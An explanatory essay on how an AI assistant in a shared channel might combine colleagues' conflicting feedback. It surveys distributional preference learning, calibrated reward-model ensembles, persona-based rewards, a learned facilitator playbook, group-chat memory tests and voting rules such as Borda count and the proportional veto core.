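Suppose four colleagues score two replies out of 10. All four give the first reply a 5, while two give the second a 9 and two give it a 1, so both replies average 5. If the colleagues compare the replies directly, they split 2 to 2, and a Bradley–Terry model also gives both the same score. But the assistant should respond differently to each reply. The first needs better writing, because everyone finds it only passable. The second may need no rewriting, but the colleagues should probably talk before anyone sends it.

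Multiplying each reply's four scores would distinguish the replies, since the products are 625 and 81. But a developer who stored only the average can't recover the separate scores.

Even so, a shared conversation needs one next message. Ruth and Ingrid will read the same notice, so someone eventually has to combine their wishes. Keeping their feedback separate only postpones this, as in the Habermas Machine. The delay is useful because the assistant will know who is present and what the message is for when it combines the feedback, but it still has to choose an aggregation rule.

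### Predicting a spread of scores

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, who proved the theorem about Borda count, also proposed a way to preserve disagreement in pooled feedback. Their method, distributional preference learning, predicts a spread of possible scores for each reply. In one version, the spread is a bell curve with mean μ and variance *v*, and the chance that someone prefers one reply to another is

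$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_1 - \mu_2}{\sqrt{v_1 + v_2}}\right)$$

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability, much as the logistic function does. For the same gap between the means, a wider spread in either reply's scores brings the probability closer to 50%. Another version assigns a probability to each of several fixed score levels, so a reply's score distribution can have one peak for people who like it and another for people who don't.

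This version can reproduce the launch notice votes, which a single score per reply could not. Suppose Reply X, the short apology, always scores 6 and Reply Y, the bare date, always scores 5. Reply Z, the full explanation, has a 60% chance of scoring 8 and a 40% chance of scoring 2. Z then beats each of the others 60% of the time and X always beats Y, which matches the five colleagues' votes.

The votes don't determine how far apart Z's scores should be, though. If Z's lower score were 4 instead of 2, the predicted votes would be the same, but Z's average would rise from 5.6 to 6.4 and overtake X's. So the method can show that people disagree about Z, but not how much its critics dislike it.

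A developer can use the spread to be cautious, for example by scoring each reply near the bottom of its range. Siththaranjan and colleagues did this with the more flexible version, trained on annotations that mixed judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness. Their reward model gave harmful answers the higher score about half as often as an ordinary one trained on the same data.

The method doesn't use names, so its predictions are about a population. A wide spread could mean that two people disagree or that everyone is unsure. The predictions also don't show whether the people who dislike Z also dislike another controversial reply. Offering both replies might satisfy everyone if different people dislike each one, but it would leave anyone who dislikes both with nothing they like.

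### Several reward models instead of one

In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, published in 2025, Daniel Halpern, Evi Micha and colleagues proposed training a set of reward models that disagree as often as people do. If 60% of people prefer one reply to another, reward models with 60% of the total weight should prefer it too. With *w*ⱼ for the weight of reward model *r*ⱼ, the condition for every pair of replies is

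$$\sum_{j \,:\, r_j(x,y_1) > r_j(x,y_2)} w_j \;\approx\; \text{share of people who prefer } y_1 \text{ to } y_2$$

Two models are enough for pairwise calibration on the launch notice. One has a weight of 0.4 and ranks the replies X, Y, Z. The other has a weight of 0.6 and ranks them Z, X, Y. Together they match all three votes exactly.

The paper proves that a small set of reward models can represent a large population accurately. Random sampling helps explain why. If a developer drew 25 people at random and fitted a perfect reward model to each, the share of models preferring one response in any pair would typically be within 10 percentage points of the share of the population preferring it.

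The training data doesn't need names or predefined groups, only the share of people on each side of each comparison. This makes the data easier to collect, but the shares may not show which reply is the best compromise. Suppose half of a group ranks three replies A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. B is everyone's second choice. If the halves instead rank them B, A, C and C, A, B, everyone's second choice is A. Every pair splits evenly in both cases, so a set of reward models could match the shares perfectly and still lead to the wrong compromise. A developer who knew which judgements came from the same person could tell the two cases apart.

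### Learning each person's taste from their history

To predict what Ruth in particular will think, a reward model needs information about her. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, which also covers training on rewritten replies, describes one way to supply it. A language model reads a person's past conversations and writes a short summary of their preferences, called a persona. The assistant then drafts 64 replies to a new request *x*, and a reward model scores each draft *y* in light of the persona *p*ᵤ:

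$$r(y \mid x, p_u)$$

The highest- and lowest-scoring drafts become a training pair. The assistant also receives the persona during training, so it can learn to write differently for different people.

In a channel shared by five colleagues, a developer could score each draft reply once with each colleague's persona, then use an aggregation rule to choose among the drafts. If the assistant used only the persona of whoever typed the request, it would serve one dominant user, as Yang and colleagues warn that most systems do.

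The personas in the study suggest that some tastes are easier to guess than others. Among 5,000 ChatGPT users in the WildChat collection, 84.5% preferred a serious tone and 4.9% a casual one. Expansive answers were preferred by 49.9% and concise ones by 36.0%, while the rest had no clear preference on length. With no history for Omar, an assistant could reasonably guess that he wants a serious notice, but not whether he wants a long one.

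Training with persona-based rewards gave a 77.9% win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, the highest of the methods the team compared. That benchmark uses separate requests with no user history, so the result shows that the replies were good in general, not that the reward model predicted individual tastes. The team also reports better personalization on conversations held back from training, and a human study supported this finding.

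A persona can also mislead because a person's preferences can vary by task. The team found that some users wanted step-by-step reasoning in math but quick takeaways in everyday advice, so Ruth's private chats may be a poor guide to how she wants customer notices written. She also may not want colleagues to see replies shaped by those chats.

| Method | What it needs | Would one conversation supply it? |
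|---|---|---|
| Distributional preference learning | Many comparisons, without names | No, but its few comparisons could join a larger pool |
| Pairwise calibration | Several people's judgements of the same pairs, without names | Only if the assistant shows everyone the same drafts |
| Persona-based rewards | A long history for each named person | Rarely, though months in the same channel might |

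WildChat conversations average 2.54 turns, and the team kept only users with enough history and meaningful feedback. A conversation of that length shared by five people would reveal very little about any one of them.

### A facilitator that learned from everyone's comments

An assistant can learn from written comments without first converting them to scores. In *Learning to GUIDE the Group*, Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2026) had an AI facilitator join small groups' text chats to guide the discussion, and it learned from every member's written comments. The lessons formed a playbook of rules in plain English.

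The team first recruited 432 people in groups of three. Each group had three short conversations: an open discussion of a policy, a negotiation over money, and a choice of charity that had to be unanimous. A facilitator joined in, with instructions the researchers had written for each task. After each conversation, all three participants rated the experience and explained their ratings.

A language model then read the transcripts, ratings, comments and outcomes of ten conversations at a time and suggested lessons. Another model used these lessons to add, edit, merge or delete rules in an initially empty playbook. An AI judge compared the facilitator's choices under the new playbook with its choices under the previous one, and the judge's criticisms fed into the next round. After 30 rounds, the playbook had 53 rules.

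On conversations held back from training, the judge preferred the learned playbook to the researchers' instructions 61.4% of the time, counting ties as half. The team then tried the playbook with 154 new groups of three:

| Average result | Researchers' instructions | Learned playbook |
|---|---|---|
| "There was friction and anger," out of 5 | 1.60 | 1.42 |
| Comfortable speaking up, out of 5 | 4.63 | 4.69 |
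| Felt heard, out of 5 | 4.35 | 4.40 |
| Facilitator made the discussion more productive, out of 5 | 3.96 | 3.66 |
| Groups that agreed on a charity | 88.2% | 83.8% |
| Facilitator's words per conversation | 203 | 144 |

The fall in friction is the clearest benefit. The gain in comfort is tiny, and the differences in feeling heard and in agreement could easily be due to chance. The team didn't randomly assign groups to the two facilitators, because it ran one study after the other. People in the second study began with lower expectations of AI facilitators, which explains much, but not all, of the drop in the productivity rating.

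It is also unclear how much the participants' comments helped. By the team's count, 25 of the 53 rules came only from the human conversations and surveys, 14 only from the judge's criticisms, and 14 from both. But learning from both sources had a win rate of 51.6%, compared with 51.0% for learning from the judge alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Those runs used an earlier judge that matched human opinion less well, and any such test favors training on the judge's own criticisms.

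The model that reads the participants' comments must account for all of them, including the negative ones, and link each to the moment that prompted it. The procedure has no rule for weighing one participant's comment against another's. The model then writes lessons that pair a visible signal in the conversation with a response, so contradictory comments can become rules for different situations. If one person complains about interruptions and another wishes the facilitator had challenged the group more, both may be right about different moments. Under the final playbook, the facilitator keeps quiet while messages are arriving quickly and asks for reasons when a group agrees early without giving any.

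This works well when people are reacting to different circumstances. But Ruth and Ingrid disagree about the same notice at the same moment, so no such condition would satisfy both. A language model would decide whose comment became a rule, and everyone would get the same playbook. Liu and colleagues collect each person's feedback separately but still merge it, in words instead of numbers.

*ChatMuse* (Zhou, Alghofaili and colleagues, 2026) describes a headset assistant for face-to-face group conversations that takes feedback only from the person wearing it. The assistant analyzes the speech and body language of everyone present, privately shows the wearer suggestions for what to say or do, and adapts to how the wearer responds. In a test with six groups of three, most participants found it helpful, though some said it gave advice they didn't need or gave none when they needed it.

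An early trial with 10 other people shows that this arrangement can miss complaints from the rest of the group. A researcher controlled the prompts, and one wearer liked how they brought a wandering conversation back to its topic. Someone in the same group thought the wearer seemed more engaged, but complained that the wearer had cut in while the others were trying to chat casually. An assistant that learned only from the wearer would probably have treated those prompts as a success.

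### Attaching a judgement to the right person

Separate feedback is useful only if the assistant remembers who gave it. *One Assistant, Many Memories* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of memory on 50 real Chinese group chats that included an assistant, with about 80,000 messages in total. The test included questions about what the group had said and requests for something useful, such as a travel reminder, that depended on details from earlier messages.

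The recall score is the share of required facts that a reply recovered. The use score measures how well a reply met a checklist written for that request, with deductions for errors such as relying on an outdated plan. Both have a maximum of 1.

| System | Recall | Use | Use when memories conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-flash with the earlier chat | 0.669 | 0.469 | 0.374 |
| GPT-5.6-terra with the earlier chat | 0.570 | 0.431 | 0.303 |
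| GPT-5.6-terra with EverMemOS | 0.621 | 0.247 | 0.253 |
| GPT-5.6-terra with xMemory | 0.546 | 0.203 | 0.220 |
| GPT-5.6-terra with LightMem | 0.227 | 0.139 | 0.094 |

EverMemOS, xMemory and LightMem are memory systems that store extracts or summaries for the model to look up. GPT-5.6-terra recalled more with EverMemOS than when given the chat itself, but used much less of what it recalled.

In one test, three people had reacted to a video. One was stunned, another found the sound harsh, and the third was frightened. With xMemory, the model matched all three reactions to the right people. With LightMem, it assigned them to the wrong people and added unrelated details, so it scored 0 out of 3. This shows that a current system can mix up who felt what, but it is a single example, and the paper doesn't give an overall rate for such mistakes.

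If the assistant swapped Ruth's and Ingrid's votes on the launch notice, the result of an election with equal weights would not change. The swap would matter if Ingrid left the channel, because the assistant would then discard Ruth's opinion and keep Ingrid's. It would also matter if their votes had different weights, or if the assistant told everyone what each of them wanted.

The conflicts in this test are easier to resolve than the colleagues' dispute because the group had already agreed on a new answer in each one, such as an earlier departure date, and the assistant only had to notice the change. Ruth and Ingrid haven't agreed on anything, so the latest message isn't necessarily the one to follow.

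Hu and colleagues also searched five groups by keyword for complaints about the assistant and found 423 negative messages sent right after one of its replies. Only 97 corrected the assistant about the group's members, facts or plans, such as by pointing out that someone had completed four worksheets, not three. The rest included messages to other people and disputes about general knowledge. A developer who treated every negative message after a reply as criticism of that reply would be wrong much of the time.

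One remedy is to record whom each fact concerns, when it applies, whether it is still current, and a quotation that supports it. The assistant then treats these records as conditions that its reply must meet. This method raised the three memory systems' average use scores by 0.02 to 0.04. A similar record for feedback might show that Paul objected to Reply X on Tuesday because it omitted the cause, and that his objection applies to notices about delays.

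### One assistant or one for each person?

Giving each person their own assistant and letting the assistants negotiate would also avoid merging people's wishes. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared this arrangement with a single coordinator that served everyone. It simulated four settings in which users wanted more than a shared resource could provide: researchers sharing a computing budget, programmers who had to merge code before a deadline, patients needing urgent appointments at a full clinic, and friends sharing a food order or a booking.

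Separate agents usually did worse, even when they could message one another. The table gives the share of the best achievable result:

| Setting | Opus 5, one coordinator | Opus 5, separate agents | Sonnet 5, one coordinator | Sonnet 5, separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Code deadline | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

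In the group orders and bookings, one user made a specific request, such as for only a side dish, and the coordinator honored it about twice as often as the separate agents did. The agent that placed the order had almost always been sent the request, but the message had reached its working context by then in only 47–67% of cases. When the software blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, the request was honored in 73% of retries of Opus 5's failed attempts, compared with 46% when the team repeated them without the block.

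The gap can be avoided. At the clinic, better instructions raised the separate Opus 5 agents to 95%, above a coordinator without those instructions.

Paliskara and colleagues studied agents that act for people, not feedback that people give on replies, and they didn't train a model on anyone's ratings. The coordinator received each user's own request rather than an average, so its success supports having one assistant that knows what each person wants and doesn't count against keeping their feedback separate. To test this directly, researchers could give the same assistant feedback labeled with each person's name in some conversations and only the group's average in others, then compare how satisfied people were with its next replies.

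### Replies that leave the choice open

Sometimes the assistant can reply without choosing a side, for example by posting X and Z together and asking which the group prefers. This also produces better feedback, because five named people would be judging the same two drafts, whereas a single draft had received two reactions and a correction.

The assistant influences the result by choosing which drafts to show. If it offers only X and Y, the three people who want a full explanation can't vote for one. It should offer drafts that represent the main positions and tell people they can ask for something else. Customers will still receive only one notice, so this approach suits a draft that the group can discuss before sending.

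The assistant could instead describe the disagreement. It might write that Paul wants the notice to explain the cause, that Ruth reacted with a heart to the short version, that Ingrid gave it a thumbs-down, and that Omar and Lena haven't commented. It should report only what people have done in the channel, because "Ruth opposes an explanation" would be a guess. If naming people would be awkward, the assistant could describe the positions without names.

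Ordinary majority rules may not reward this kind of reply (Reply S). If each of the five likes their own side's notice best, S second and the other side's notice last, Z beats both X and S by 3 to 2. The Schulze method therefore picks Z, and Borda count does too. An assistant trained on those results would learn to take the majority's side instead of describing the disagreement. The proportional veto core gives larger groups more power to block a reply. If the assistant is equally likely to draft X, Z and S, Ruth and Omar can block Z and the other three can block X, so only S remains.

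The assistant can also ask the group to decide. Under the playbook that Liu and colleagues' facilitator learned, the facilitator should leave the final choice about dividing money to the participants and encourage them to design their own fair way out of a deadlock. The facilitator may also close a discussion by recording that the participants fundamentally disagree. The team tested the playbook as a whole, so there is no evidence about these individual rules.

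Like real votes, such questions are best kept for important messages that are likely to split the group. Keeping each person's feedback separate helps the assistant spot those messages. For the launch notice, the assistant could ask the group whether to explain the cause. It could set a deadline of 3 p.m. and say that Ingrid will decide if the group hasn't agreed by then, since she is responsible for the launch.
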